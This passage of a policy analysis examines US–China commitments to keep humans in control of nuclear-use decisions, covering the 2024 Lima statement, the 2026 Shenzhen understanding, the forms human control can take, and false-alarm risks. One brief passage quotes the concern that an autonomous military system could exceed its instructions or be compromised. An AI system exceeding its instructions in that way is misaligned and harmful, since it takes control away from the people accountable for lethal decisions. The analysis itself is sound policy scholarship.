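The PLA's hopes for AI are well documented. It calls the integration of AI into its operations and strategy "intelligentization". RAND (2026), which studied more than 100 articles from 16 PLA-linked journals, reports that this is one of Xi's top priorities and supports the goal of matching or surpassing the US military by mid-century. In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) studied the PLA's ambitions for AI in command, communications, intelligence and targeting, among other fields, by examining thousands of requests it sent to suppliers in 2023 and 2024. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a US policy institute, told the US government broadcaster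 VOA that the PLA wants AI to speed up its decisions so that it can act before its enemies do.

A promise to keep humans in charge could limit that speed, and it might leave China behind if the United States later broke its own promise. The Carnegie Endowment notes that Chinese experts worry especially about "technical lagging", and that China often develops weapons technology to master it, without necessarily deploying it. A military with that approach could want to experiment with automated nuclear command even if it never meant to use it.

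Yet the PLA's own writers are often wary of AI. *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, a paper from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, draws on 59 Chinese-language articles published between 2020 and 2022 by PLA officers and researchers, defence engineers and academics. It found that several Chinese analysts doubted whether the PLA could develop trustworthy AI, protect its networks or keep communications working in a major war. They worried about poor data, inadequate sensors and weak testing. Many of them wanted the PLA to use only AI that it could trust, contrary to what some Americans had assumed.

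CSET's *Could AI Lead to the Escalation of Conflict?* summarises a separate article by Sam Bresnick, based on the same research, which found that many Chinese defence experts feared AI could cause rapid and uncontrollable escalation, even to nuclear war. American officials were expressing similar concerns. According to The Washington Times (2023), the China Aerospace Studies Institute found that the PLA was reluctant to use AI in combat because officers feared that they could not control or trust it and that enemies could penetrate it.

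The PLA's political structure is another reason for caution. Every major unit has a commander and a political commissar with equal authority, an arrangement the Party created to keep control of the army. Leaders who want two people overseeing each major unit are unlikely to let software decide on nuclear war. Larry Wortzel, an American specialist on the PLA, told The Washington Times in 2025 that the arrangement could slow down decisions made with AI.

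None of this evidence is conclusive. Articles in military journals show what officers are willing and allowed to publish, and a request to a supplier shows what a unit wants. Neither reveals what the Central Military Commission has decided about nuclear weapons. But the public material says a good deal about using AI to find targets and advise commanders, and it contains no sign that officers want to automate the decision to launch.

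The explanation also does not account for General Jing declining his invitation in 2006, long before military AI was a serious subject between the two countries. If the PLA had wanted to keep the option of automating the launch decision, Xi gave it up in Lima, at least on paper. He did not give up using AI for early warning or advice, the uses Chinese officers write about most.

### How well the explanations fit

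The table compares the six explanations with the main parts of the record, starting with the one that accounts for the most.

| Explanation | Refusal of official nuclear talks | Military AI kept off the agenda | No promise before Lima | Xi's agreement in Lima |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secrecy protects a smaller force | Explains most refusals | Plausible | Does not explain the delay | Fits, since the promise revealed nothing |
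| Only the top leadership can approve | Explains the silence of officers, but not the motive | Plausible | Partly explains the delay | Fits well |
| China's conditions came first | Explains much of it | Weak | Only if China was waiting for better relations | Contradicts the demands for no first use and mutual vulnerability |
| Little to gain | Partly explains it | Plausible | Plausible | Fits if the joint form mattered |
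| Punishment for arms sales and sanctions | Explains interruptions | No direct evidence | Weak | Counts against it |
| The PLA wanted to keep its options on AI | Cannot explain the early refusals | Possible | Possible | Fits only if the promise left the useful options open |

Secrecy is the strongest explanation because it applies to nearly the whole period and fits what Chinese officials and experts said. The command structure is a close second. The two explain more together, since secrecy gave the PLA a reason to refuse talks and, under the command structure, nobody below Xi had a reason to argue with it. Xi avoided both obstacles by making a promise himself that disclosed nothing about Chinese forces.

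China's conditions rank third among the reasons. They mattered a great deal in the nuclear talks, where Washington never gave the answers Beijing wanted, but Xi did not insist on them for AI. The lack of benefit better explains why Beijing was slow to make the promise than why it avoided talks for two decades. Punishment explains particular suspensions but little of what happened between them.

The wish to keep options open is the least likely explanation, though it would be the most alarming if true. Evidence that China planned to automate nuclear launch would make it much more likely. The published evidence suggests that the military wants faster machines to advise its commanders but does not yet trust those machines very much.

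## The leaders' statement and how it differed

Biden and Xi met for the last time as leaders on 16 November 2024, two months before Biden left office. They talked for about 90 minutes at Xi's hotel in Lima, during a regional economic summit. Afterwards both governments said the two men saw a "need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". China had never made such a statement before, according to MPR News' *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024).

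### A year of negotiation

The two sides almost certainly negotiated the agreement before the meeting, although GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* (2024) says the leaders "hashed out" the agreement there. At the briefing afterwards, a reporter said the two sides had obviously negotiated the sentence in advance, and asked whether Beijing's position had moved. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, did not dispute the point about advance negotiation. He replied that there had been no agreement at the Woodside summit in 2023 and there was one now, and left the reporters "to fill in the gaps" (White House, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden’s Meeting*, 2024).

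Sullivan later wrote in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (2026) that the statement had taken more than a year to negotiate. A month later, in PBS's *Fmr. National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on China, the U.S. & the AI Race* (2026), he said it had taken nearly a year. The Lima meeting came a year and a day after Woodside, so by either account the work seems to have begun around the time of the earlier summit. Biden's aides said at that time that Sullivan would pursue the nuclear question with Wang Yi. Jacob Stokes and Daniel Remler of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington policy institute, also say the negotiations took a year in CNAS's *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026), and call the diplomacy "grinding".

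Little of that diplomacy is public, but the American requests seem to have narrowed. In his 2023 speech on arms control, Sullivan suggested requiring a human in the loop for the "command, control and deployment" of nuclear weapons, as Deccan Herald's *US will try to bring China into arms control talks* reported. By May 2024, the request to China from Paul Dean of the State Department covered only the decision to use them. The Lima sentence matches Dean's version. Chinese negotiators may have cut down a longer American text, or the Americans may have offered the short one because they thought Beijing could accept it.

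Preparations for the leaders' meeting began with Sullivan's visit to Beijing in late August 2024, a senior official said on a White House press call shortly before Lima. In September, while those preparations were under way, China declined to endorse the nuclear clause at the Seoul summit. When a reporter in Lima asked what had led Beijing to change its position, Sullivan said that only the Chinese could answer.

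His later essay gives two reasons why the talks were slow. The first is that Chinese officials are inherently sceptical of American proposals to reduce risk, which the PLA's record amply confirms. The second is that Russia had opposed similar language in multilateral bodies, so by agreeing to it with Washington, Beijing would reveal a difference with its partner. This would be a real drawback for China, unrelated to the secrecy of its forces, and could help explain why Beijing took so long over a promise that disclosed nothing. However, the evidence is one American negotiator's recollection, and he has an interest in presenting the statement as hard to get.

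The United States does not seem to have made a concession on technology in exchange for the sentence. Xi criticised American export controls in his opening remarks, and Biden defended them.

### One sentence in several versions

The two governments do not seem to have signed a text. When a reporter asked what the agreement would look like, Sullivan pointed to the American readout, the government's official summary of the meeting. Neither government's readout mentions a signing or a separate document. Sullivan now calls the result a "joint statement", but the governments published it as the same sentence in two separately written readouts.

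The American text is the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden’s Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). China's Foreign Ministry issued two texts in English. The main one is *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024). About three and a half hours later, the ministry posted a spokesperson's account, *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024).

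| Point | American readout | Chinese readout | Chinese spokesperson's overview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier AI talks were "candid and constructive" | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Each side co-sponsored the other's UN resolution on AI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Need to address the risks of AI systems and make AI safer | Yes | No | Yes |
| More international cooperation, and AI for good | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | Leaders "affirmed" the need | Leaders "stressed" the need | Leaders "affirmed" the need |
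| Prudence in developing military AI | Yes | No | Yes |

Both governments' summaries include the nuclear sentence, and the English wording is identical after the verb. One summary uses "affirmed" and the other "stressed", which is, if anything, a little firmer.

The two governments agreed on more in Lima than China's main readout suggests. Beijing chose to include only the nuclear point in that readout, but the ministry's overview lists the points on AI risk and military prudence among the "common understandings" reached there. Disagreement therefore does not explain why the main readout left out the passage on military AI.

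The Chinese-language version, as reported by Han and Yang of the state news agency Xinhua, follows the shorter text. The nuclear point has its own sentence in English, but in Chinese it is the last clause of a long sentence on AI governance, after international cooperation and AI for good: 应维持由人类控制核武器使用的决定. Out of context, the clause could also mean upholding a decision that humans control the use of nuclear weapons. The ministry's English removes the ambiguity, and the practical difference would be small.

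None of the official versions of the nuclear sentence mentions AI, but a short English item from Xinhua, *Xi, Biden affirm need to enhance international AI cooperation* (2024), reported that the leaders called for human control "instead of AI". The White House put the sentence between two others about AI, so readers probably understood the connection. But its wording would apply to any automatic trigger, however primitive, as would the Pentagon's 2022 pledge.

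The leaders' statement is worded more cautiously than most later descriptions of it. The leaders affirmed a "need", but neither government wrote that it "will" do anything. The sentence sets out a principle for nuclear weapons in general, in the manner of earlier Chinese papers on AI, and does not refer to either country's own weapons. The verb "maintain" also implies that humans are already in control, so neither military had to change anything.

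American accounts have since described a stronger commitment than the statement made. Sullivan told PBS that the two countries had agreed, "as a matter of policy", never to let an AI decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Stokes and Remler write that Xi agreed to ensure that humans would always make the final decision. These are fair readings of what the leaders must have meant, because a leader who affirmed the need for human control and then automated the decision would clearly have broken his word. But the wording leaves Xi more room to argue otherwise than a sentence beginning "China will" would have.

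### The statement beside the earlier promises

The two governments already had the American pledge of 2022 and China's policy of no first use. The Lima sentence replaced neither.

| | American pledge | China's no first use | Lima statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who speaks | The Pentagon in 2022; the Trump administration repeated it in 2026 | The Chinese government, since 1964 | Biden and Xi |
| To whom | The world in general | The world in general | Each other, then the public |
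| What is covered | The human role in "informing and executing" a president's decision to begin or end nuclear use | The circumstances in which China would use nuclear weapons | Control over the decision to use nuclear weapons |
| What is returned | Nothing | Nothing | The same affirmation from the other leader |
| Form | A sentence in a policy document | A declared policy, restated regularly | The same sentence in two readouts |
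| Who can revoke it | The US government | The Chinese leadership | Either side, without the other's consent |

In Lima, Washington got the word of Xi himself, who could speak for the PLA because he chairs the Central Military Commission. The Chinese readout names two civilian officials who attended with him, Wang Yi and Cai Qi, a member of the Party's top leadership.

Every Chinese version identifies Xi as state president, an office that does not command the PLA. An officer who wanted to ignore the sentence could argue that the chairman of the Central Military Commission never issued it. This is very unlikely, since Xi holds both offices, but a written order from the Commission would be better evidence that the PLA has to comply, and no such order is public.

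Unlike either earlier promise, the statement was also mutual. But it included no penalties, exit procedure or way to check compliance, so if either side gave up human control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, the other could do little more than protest.

Washington accepted a narrower text than its own pledge to get China to join. The American pledge extends to informing and carrying out the president's decision, while the Lima sentence mentions only the decision and leaves the use of AI at every other step to each government. The American pledge also covers the decision to end nuclear use, which the leaders did not mention. Failing to end nuclear use could be as deadly as starting it by mistake, but nothing suggests that the two sides discussed that decision.

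The leaders' narrower statement did not change American policy, since the 2022 pledge stayed in force. As a result, Washington publicly holds itself to a higher standard than the one Beijing accepted.

China's earlier position was mostly about deterrence. Liang (2026) reports that its white paper of November 2025 restated no first use and said China would keep its nuclear capabilities at the minimum its security required. Both points concern the purpose and size of a force meant for retaliation. The United States was already trying to prevent mistakes two years before Lima, when the Pentagon included the American pledge among its safeguards against accidental and unauthorised launch. At Lima, China's leader joined that effort for the first time.

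At the briefing, Sullivan also distinguished arms control, which concerns how many weapons a country has and where it deploys them, from nuclear risk reduction, which covers all the practices for avoiding mistakes and miscalculation. He described the Lima sentence as risk reduction. This probably made it easier for Xi to accept, because Beijing had suspended the diplomats' arms control talks in July and could agree to the sentence without resuming them or discussing warheads.

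### Was it cheap?

The argument for giving the statement little weight is that neither government planned to let software start a nuclear war, so each promised to refrain from something it had no wish to do. Mark MacCarthy and Carl Schonander (2026) make a careful version of this argument in a Brookings commentary, *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. They argue that neither side's restraint depended on the other's, because each thought restraint was a good idea for its own reasons and said so when the leaders met. In their view, the two governments negotiated the timing and setting of the announcement but did not need to negotiate the policy.

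The evidence mostly suggests that neither country was about to give AI control of nuclear weapons. Sullivan told reporters that he saw no imminent risk of anyone doing so. The United States had made its pledge two years earlier, and Chinese officers have shown no desire in their published work to automate the launch decision.

The statement was probably easy for Beijing to abide by but awkward to agree to, since otherwise it could have agreed at Woodside. Beijing had to say something about its nuclear command together with the United States, after avoiding that for two decades, and possibly against Russia's wishes. "Timing and setting" may therefore have been most of what was at stake for the Chinese side. Sullivan has given conflicting accounts of how hard the agreement was to reach. In January 2026 he wrote that with the Chinese government there is no such thing as low-hanging fruit, but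 in February he told PBS that the agreement had been "relatively low hanging fruit".

The promise, which is easy to keep now, might also become difficult. If warning times shrink and machines become better than officers at judging an attack, some general in either country will propose letting a system respond by itself. Opponents of the proposal could then cite the leaders' statement. This benefit is modest and depends on future leaders caring what Biden and Xi said in 2024.

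The main defence of the statement was that later talks could build on it. "You need to start somewhere," Sullivan said in Lima. He thought the greater danger was in the long term, if two nuclear powers with advanced AI could not reach a common view on anything. He avoided predicting further steps, which he said would be up to Beijing. He also said he had received no assurances that Donald Trump, who had just won the presidential election, would carry the agreement forward.

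Several analysts then proposed ways to use it.

- *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025), a paper from Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, included among its options an official dialogue on military AI that would build on the agreement.
- Stokes and Remler wanted Trump to reaffirm the commitment and hand it to working-level experts, who would settle what carrying it out meant in practice. They also wanted talks on AI in conventional weapons.
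- Chatham House's *Xi and Trump won’t discuss China’s growing nuclear arsenal* (2026) expected no agreement on limiting nuclear weapons. The comment, which the Indian disarmament group CNDP also carried, praised the 2024 statement for easing fears of automated launch and for proving that major powers could agree on the subject. It suggested that Trump and Xi might reaffirm it and go further.

Chris McGuire disagreed that the 2024 agreement would lead to much more. His paper *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* calls it sensible and important, but not a template for harder agreements that would constrain China's development of AI. He wrote that even among military uses, nuclear weapons are "likely a class of one", because there is no other capability for which both countries would willingly give up the advantages of AI. His doubts deserve more weight because he led policy on AI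 and China at Biden's National Security Council, and so had every reason to promote the administration's achievement.

Little had come of the statement by shortly before Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026. When Trump and Xi met in South Korea in October 2025, China raised AI as a general area for cooperation, according to Stokes and Remler. The leaders did not discuss it in depth, and no further talks had taken place by the following May. Interest revived that spring because of computer hacking. MacCarthy and Schonander date the turning point to 7 April 2026, when the American company Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos had found previously unknown flaws in software and that the company would not release the model publicly. The statement may have made an agreement with Beijing easier to imagine, but the two governments started talking again because of alarm about hacking.

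Admirers of the statement can also overstate its importance. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* concedes that it was brief, non-binding and easy to dismiss, but says it was more than the two governments had agreed on any other shared problem in fifteen years. The Lima readout contains a counterexample, since Biden also welcomed China's new controls on 55 dangerous drugs and the chemicals used to make them, and its closure of companies that supplied those chemicals. The nuclear sentence required no such change in China's conduct.

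### Beijing and Washington, 2026

Trump paid a state visit to Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. Afterwards his treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two countries would set up a protocol on best practices for keeping AI models away from "nonstate actors", such as terrorists and criminals. On 19 May the Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun confirmed that the leaders had agreed to an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. MacCarthy and Schonander describe both announcements but mention no new commitment on nuclear decisions. In July, their example of a mutual understanding was the one reached under Biden.

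The summit also produced the phrase "a constructive China–U.S. relationship of strategic stability". Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) presents this as a new vision for the two countries. If Tong Zhao is right about how Chinese leaders use "strategic stability", the phrase describes the whole relationship and isn't specifically about nuclear weapons, though an American arms control specialist might think it is.

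Xi visited the White House in September. According to the Chinese readout, the two countries could continue their dialogue and jointly prevent the misuse of AI, and "AI must be kept under human control". Lonergan thinks this echoes the Lima statement. The wording is similar, but the Lima statement was about human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, while the September readout is about human control of AI. Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative had already called for that in 2023, before he and Biden agreed to anything on nuclear weapons. Read on its own, the September sentence returns to Beijing's general principle for all AI.

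It does not cancel the Lima sentence either, because a government can consistently hold both positions, and China evidently does. The passages Lonergan quotes from the American account of the September meeting cover a new AI dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents, but contain no matching phrase about human control.

### The understanding in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again in November 2026 in Shenzhen, China. On 20 November, Bessent told CNBC in Washington that the two leaders had reached an agreement on the military use of AI. He referred to AI as "SI", for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term since September. The fullest account is a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

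In the interview, Bessent described the agreement in three ways that differ in scope. He said that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and that both sides agreed that nobody should launch a "major military operation" without human involvement. The first version would cover even a single drone choosing a target. The last covers only the start of a large operation, which no government is likely to leave to a computer anyway. Reuters' headline and opening sentence follow the first version.

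On any of these readings, the understanding extends beyond nuclear weapons, which would be a real advance on Lima. It would also contradict McGuire's prediction that the two countries would not restrain themselves in any other area. By his reasoning, the narrow version is probably closer to the truth, because it would deprive neither military of anything useful. The standard is also lower, because Lima called for human "control" over a decision, whereas in Bessent's account a human only has to be "involved".

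VOA reported that none of the written statements released after the talks included the agreement. Trump's account was vaguer than Bessent's: he told NBC that he had discussed AI with Xi and that they had agreed guardrails were good. Trump and Bessent were both describing a private conversation, and the Reuters and VOA reports don't quote any Chinese official confirming their accounts. By comparison, Guo confirmed the AI dialogue within days of the May summit, and the Chinese government published the sentence on nuclear weapons the morning after the Lima meeting, Beijing time.

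Until Beijing does something similar for Shenzhen, the understanding should count for less than the Lima statement, even though it covers a larger subject. It rests on the word of Treasury Secretary Bessent, who has no role in commanding American forces and was speaking in a television interview mostly about trade and chips. China has made no public promise that Washington could hold it to. Bessent may well have reported the conversation accurately, but Xi could have agreed with a general remark about human involvement without conceding anything, since it resembles what Chinese officials have said about AI for years.

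The politics of AI in Washington also made a precise text unlikely. During the summit in Shenzhen, Trump declared that the United States opposed any "globalist regulation" that would control or stifle the technology. His administration can consistently accept a limit on how the two militaries use AI while rejecting regulation of the companies that develop it, but a president who speaks this way is unlikely to draft detailed rules.

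### Russia and the United Nations

On 19 November, the day before Bessent's interview, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen and issued a joint declaration. They reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", as the five permanent members of the Security Council had done in 2022, and said they would hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation. They gave no date for the dialogue and announced no arms control talks.

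The declaration very probably contains nothing on AI. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* describes its other provisions, on reform of the United Nations, fuel supplies and the immunity of state officials from international courts. It mentions none on AI, and attributes the exchange about guardrails to Trump's separate meeting with Xi. The report is unlikely to have left out a clause on AI, because Moscow had not joined the other powers in promising human control before Lima, and a promise from Putin would have been one of the summit's few concrete results.

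The omission is a little surprising, because Trump's administration had repeated the American pledge in May and Xi had affirmed the principle with Biden. Only Putin would have had to agree to something new if the statement had included a sentence on human control. If Sullivan is right that Russia had opposed such language elsewhere, Putin may have been the obstacle in Shenzhen too, although no report of the summit indicates that anyone proposed such a sentence.

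In the Lima readouts, both governments noted with satisfaction that each had co-sponsored the other's United Nations General Assembly resolution on AI. Sullivan described the American one to PBS as an attempt to lay down "basic precepts" for how countries should use the technology. Supporting a resolution of that kind is weak evidence of how a government would vote on AI in nuclear command. Such a vote would require it to take a position on its own forces, and China might have to vote differently from Russia. In Lima, Xi could affirm the principle with Biden alone, without involving Russia.

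Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association welcomed the three leaders' sentence on nuclear war but said it needed to lead to action on disarmament. Putin told reporters that the declaration set no ambitious goals and that nobody would be forced to comply with it.

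## What human control covers

Neither government has publicly defined the "human control" that Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima. The phrase could describe at least three arrangements that would work very differently in a crisis.

- A human who decides. Machines may supply information, but a person weighs it and can reach a conclusion that no machine proposed.
- A human who approves. A machine recommends an action, and nothing happens until a person agrees. The person can refuse, but mostly sees the case the machine has made.
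- A human who can only stop it. The machine acts unless someone intervenes in time. If that person is dead or cut off, it goes ahead.

A human is "in the loop" if the process waits for them to decide or approve, but not if they have only a veto. In nuclear command, according to the Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human "In the Loop"*, the term has traditionally meant that someone would "verify and analyze the information" from the command systems, handle technical faults and make the launch decision. An officer who approves a recommendation he cannot check does very little of this.

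The labels can also mislead. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) point out in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* that a loitering munition (a drone that waits over an area for a target) may require human authorisation on some missions and act alone on others. They add that advisory software can shape a lethal decision without carrying it out.

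The most natural reading of the Lima sentence is that a human makes the decision. Requiring human approval would probably satisfy it too, since the sentence doesn't specify how much thought the person must give. A human veto alone is much harder to reconcile with the wording, because the machine would have made the decision and the human would only have failed to prevent it.

### Five cases

The understanding Trump and Xi reached in Shenzhen is the hardest of the promises to apply. Treasury Secretary Bessent described it in three ways, and the Chinese account differs from all of them. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes a Xinhua report in which Xi told Trump that the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control", a general principle that does not mention military decisions. Trump told reporters on 20 November that he and Xi would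 "do some joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) noted that he gave no details of their content or timing. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* observed that the governments also have to settle which actions count as "major" and how much human participation is enough.

The table gives two readings of Shenzhen. The wide reading requires human involvement in any military decision that AI makes, while the narrow one requires it only for launching a major military operation. The United States has pledged to keep a human in the loop for informing and executing the president's nuclear decisions.

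| Case | Lima sentence | American pledge | Shenzhen understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI classifies a missile warning | Allowed | Allowed if a person checks the result | Narrow: allowed. Wide: unclear |
| AI ranks the response options | Allowed | Allowed if a person checks the options | Allowed if a person then chooses |
| A system set in advance retaliates if the leaders are killed | Forbidden if no human acts at the time | Forbidden if no human acts at the time | Probably forbidden |
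| AI attacks the other side's nuclear command network by itself | Allowed | Allowed | Narrow: depends on whether the attack is "major". Wide: forbidden |
| An autonomous conventional strike hits nuclear forces | Allowed | Allowed | Narrow: allowed if a human launched the operation. Wide: forbidden |

The Lima sentence forbids only one of the five, and only in its fully automatic form.

Warning software can classify a faint track as a missile or something harmless. This doesn't conflict with the Lima sentence, because the leader still decides afterwards. It does fall under the American pledge, because the classification is critical to informing the president. A person would have to confirm the result before it went up the chain, but the pledge does not specify what that person must be able to see. An officer can form his own view if he has the raw radar data, but can do little more than approve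 the result if he sees only the word "missile" and a confidence score.

If software ranks the options, a leader might just approve the top one, especially if he has only ten minutes to decide. He also can't choose an option he isn't shown. All three promises permit this as long as a person makes the choice, although the American pledge also requires someone to check what the software produced. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* warns that AI throughout the command system may give leaders false confidence in their information. An article in War on the Rocks argued that preventing AI from seizing control of the weapons "does little to reduce the real risks of unintended nuclear launches".

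A system that retaliates after a country's leaders are killed has a precedent in the Soviet Union's Perimeter, or "Dead Hand", which Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) describe in *Out of the Loop*. Once someone had switched it on, it monitored radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors for a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one and found that it had lost its communications link to the leadership, it passed launch authority to a lower-ranking official in a protected bunker.

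So even Dead Hand left the last step to a person. It would probably comply with the Lima sentence, which does not require that person to be the leader. Without the official in the bunker, nobody would control the decision at the time of launch. The leader who switched the system on would have decided only how to respond to an attack. The machine would determine whether one had occurred, even if a government argued that the leader had made the launch decision in advance.

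A fully automatic launch system would break the American pledge in two ways, because no human would check the information or carry out the order. It is less clear whether it would break the Shenzhen understanding, since the person who switched the system on was arguably "involved". A Chinese system would have few warheads to launch outside a serious crisis, because most of China's warheads are in storage.

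Neither the Lima sentence nor the American pledge covers an AI attack on a rival's nuclear command network, because the attacker uses no nuclear weapon. Yet American and Chinese experts quoted in The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* say the victim might have only minutes to judge whether the other government had ordered the attack. One of them, Melanie Sisson of Brookings, noted that an autonomous system could malfunction, exceed its instructions or be compromised by someone else.

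War games show how dangerous hacking nuclear command systems could be, even when humans make all the decisions. Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer ran a series of games with military officers, officials and academics, some of whom could hack their opponent's nuclear command system. Schwartz and Horowitz report that many did so, and that in one scenario between 11 and 21 per cent of the groups with this ability launched a nuclear attack.

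In a conventional strike, a general might order the campaign and leave the drones to find their own targets. This would be acceptable under Bessent's narrow version because a human launched the operation. But the drones' software could misidentify vehicles in unfamiliar terrain, one of the failures Simmons-Edler and colleagues list, and destroy a nuclear missile launcher nobody meant to hit. The other side would see only that it was losing its deterrent. Some Chinese participants in the unofficial dialogue doubted that their country's no-first-use policy would survive such losses.

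### A false alarm with invented numbers

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose the chance of a nuclear attack on a given day is 1 in 100,000, and the warning system detects 99 per cent of attacks and gives a false alarm on 1 day in 10,000. If the alarm sounds, we can work out the chance that the attack is real by counting the attacks detected and the false alarms expected over a million days.

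1. An attack comes on about 10 of the million days (1,000,000 ÷ 100,000).
2. The system detects 99 per cent of those attacks, which gives 9.9 true alarms.
3. On the other 999,990 days it gives a false alarm 1 time in 10,000, which makes about 100 false alarms.
4. The total is about 109.9 alarms, of which 9.9 are true.
5. The chance that any one alarm is true is 9.9 ÷ 109.9, or about 9 per cent.

The result is surprising because the system is wrong on only about one day in 10,000. But attacks are even rarer than false alarms, so false alarms outnumber true ones by about ten to one.

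Suppose the officer on duty and everyone above him trust the alarm and order retaliation whenever it sounds. In about ten cases out of eleven, they would start a nuclear war over a false alarm. An automatic trigger connected to the same alarm would fire on exactly the same days. The missiles cannot fly without the humans in the loop, but those humans decide in name only. To do better than the trigger, they would need to use something the alarm does not contain, such as another sensor, knowledge of the political situation, or a reason to doubt the machine.

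On 26 September 1983 the Soviet warning system reported an American nuclear strike. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged it a computer error and did not report it to his superiors. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American advocacy group, he knew the system was new and untested, which gave him a reason to doubt the warning.

Better technology would help, but only partly. If AI cut false alarms to 1 day in 100,000, about half of all alarms would still be false. These false alarms would come about 274 years apart, so no serving officer would ever have seen one, and officers would trust the system almost completely.

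A second sensor helps much more, if it is independent. Suppose it has the same figures as the first. Both would give a false alarm on the same day only once in 100 million days, so a double alarm would be real about 99.9 per cent of the time. But if a shared flaw made the second sensor repeat half of the first's false alarms, a double alarm would be real only about 16 per cent of the time. Running both feeds through one AI model could introduce such a flaw. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation imagines Petrov facing dozens of high-confidence alerts at once from a modern system. If they all came from one faulty model, a single mistake would look like dozens of confirmations.

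The answer also depends heavily on how likely an attack was before the alarm sounded. In a crisis so severe that the chance of attack was 1 in 100 that day, the original system's alarm would be real about 99 per cent of the time, so the officer who trusted it would usually be right. The most important number in the calculation therefore has to come from political judgement rather than radar. The Soviet Union tried to have a computer make that judgement. Its VRYAN program estimated the risk of an American first strike, but its operators gave it mainly data that confirmed their suspicions. Schwartz and Horowitz write that this bias contributed to a scare in 1983, when Moscow raised the readiness of its nuclear forces during a NATO exercise.

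AI may still have a place in early warning. Depp and Scharre (2024) think it could reduce nuclear risk by improving detection, provided that people do not surrender their judgement to it. A tenfold cut in false alarms, for example, would mean far fewer chances to start a war by mistake.

### AI in the two nuclear systems

The Pentagon's plan for joint command, published in 2022, would connect nuclear command to a network in which AI analyses information "with increasing speed and autonomy", as Fujimoto and Benz put it. This is the fourth of the plan's five lines of effort. But the plan does not establish that AI will assess missile warnings or draft nuclear options. Progress is hard to judge from outside the Pentagon and may be hard to judge from inside too. In 2025 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, recommended that the Pentagon develop a framework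 to guide investment in the programme and measure its progress.

American specialists tend to recommend modest uses of AI. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025), an article in the Texas National Security Review, identifies opportunities in planning and in predicting which equipment needs maintenance, and argues that human judgement must be preserved in critical decisions.

China is not known to have published a comparable plan, and its officials speak in general terms. The Straits Times reports that Shen Jian, China's disarmament ambassador, told a UN meeting in June 2026 that military AI could affect strategic stability and that weapons should remain under human control. In September Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, wrote that AI had moved from a supporting role on the battlefield to a key one. He cited the war that the United States and Israel fought with Iran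 as his example, and was not describing Chinese nuclear forces.

Anything more specific about China is inference. SIPRI's Saalman wrote in February 2026 that both countries showed signs of integrating AI more deeply into "nuclear and nuclear-related systems", in The Straits Times' paraphrase. That broad category could include satellites and communications that also serve conventional forces. If China is moving towards launch on warning, as the Pentagon believes, fast automated assessment would be attractive to it, but both points are inferences.

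Conventional command systems are better documented. Simmons-Edler and colleagues list publicly known military AI from 2019 to 2024, including several American command systems already in use and one Chinese system, ChatBIT, which the PLA had only demonstrated. They describe none of these systems as nuclear. The difference between the two countries may reflect Chinese secrecy as much as an American lead. Either country could plausibly develop AI that classifies warnings or ranks nuclear options, but public sources do not show that either has it in service.

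### Experiments with people

Schwartz and Horowitz found a possible reason for leaders to hand the decision to use nuclear weapons to a machine, which is that doing so may make their threats more believable. A threat to start a nuclear war is hard to believe because carrying it out would probably be suicidal, but a leader who has handed over the decision can no longer back down. The classic comparison is with a driver in a game of chicken who throws the steering wheel out of the window.

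Three survey experiments in Britain tested the idea. Respondents read about a Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030, in which Vladimir Putin vaguely warns NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against his forces. They then read a version in which he explicitly threatens a nuclear strike if NATO does so. In some versions he decides whether to launch, while in others an AI system will launch automatically, and Western intelligence confirms that he has switched it on.

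| Sample | Did automation make the threat more believable? | Did it make people more willing to give in? |
|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public, September 2023 | Yes, by about 12 percentage points | Yes |
| About 1,060 members of the public, February 2024 | Yes | No significant difference |
| 117 members of Parliament, October 2024 | No significant difference | Yes, slightly |

In the first experiment, respondents read that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. When Schwartz and Horowitz removed that line from the later two, the effect on the public's willingness to give in was no longer significant. The members of Parliament put the chance of nuclear use at about 39 per cent with or without automation, but they were still about 9 percentage points less likely to support defying the automated threat. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the legislators may have felt less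 certain of their estimates, or may have thought an automated threat would make a retreat easier to explain to voters.

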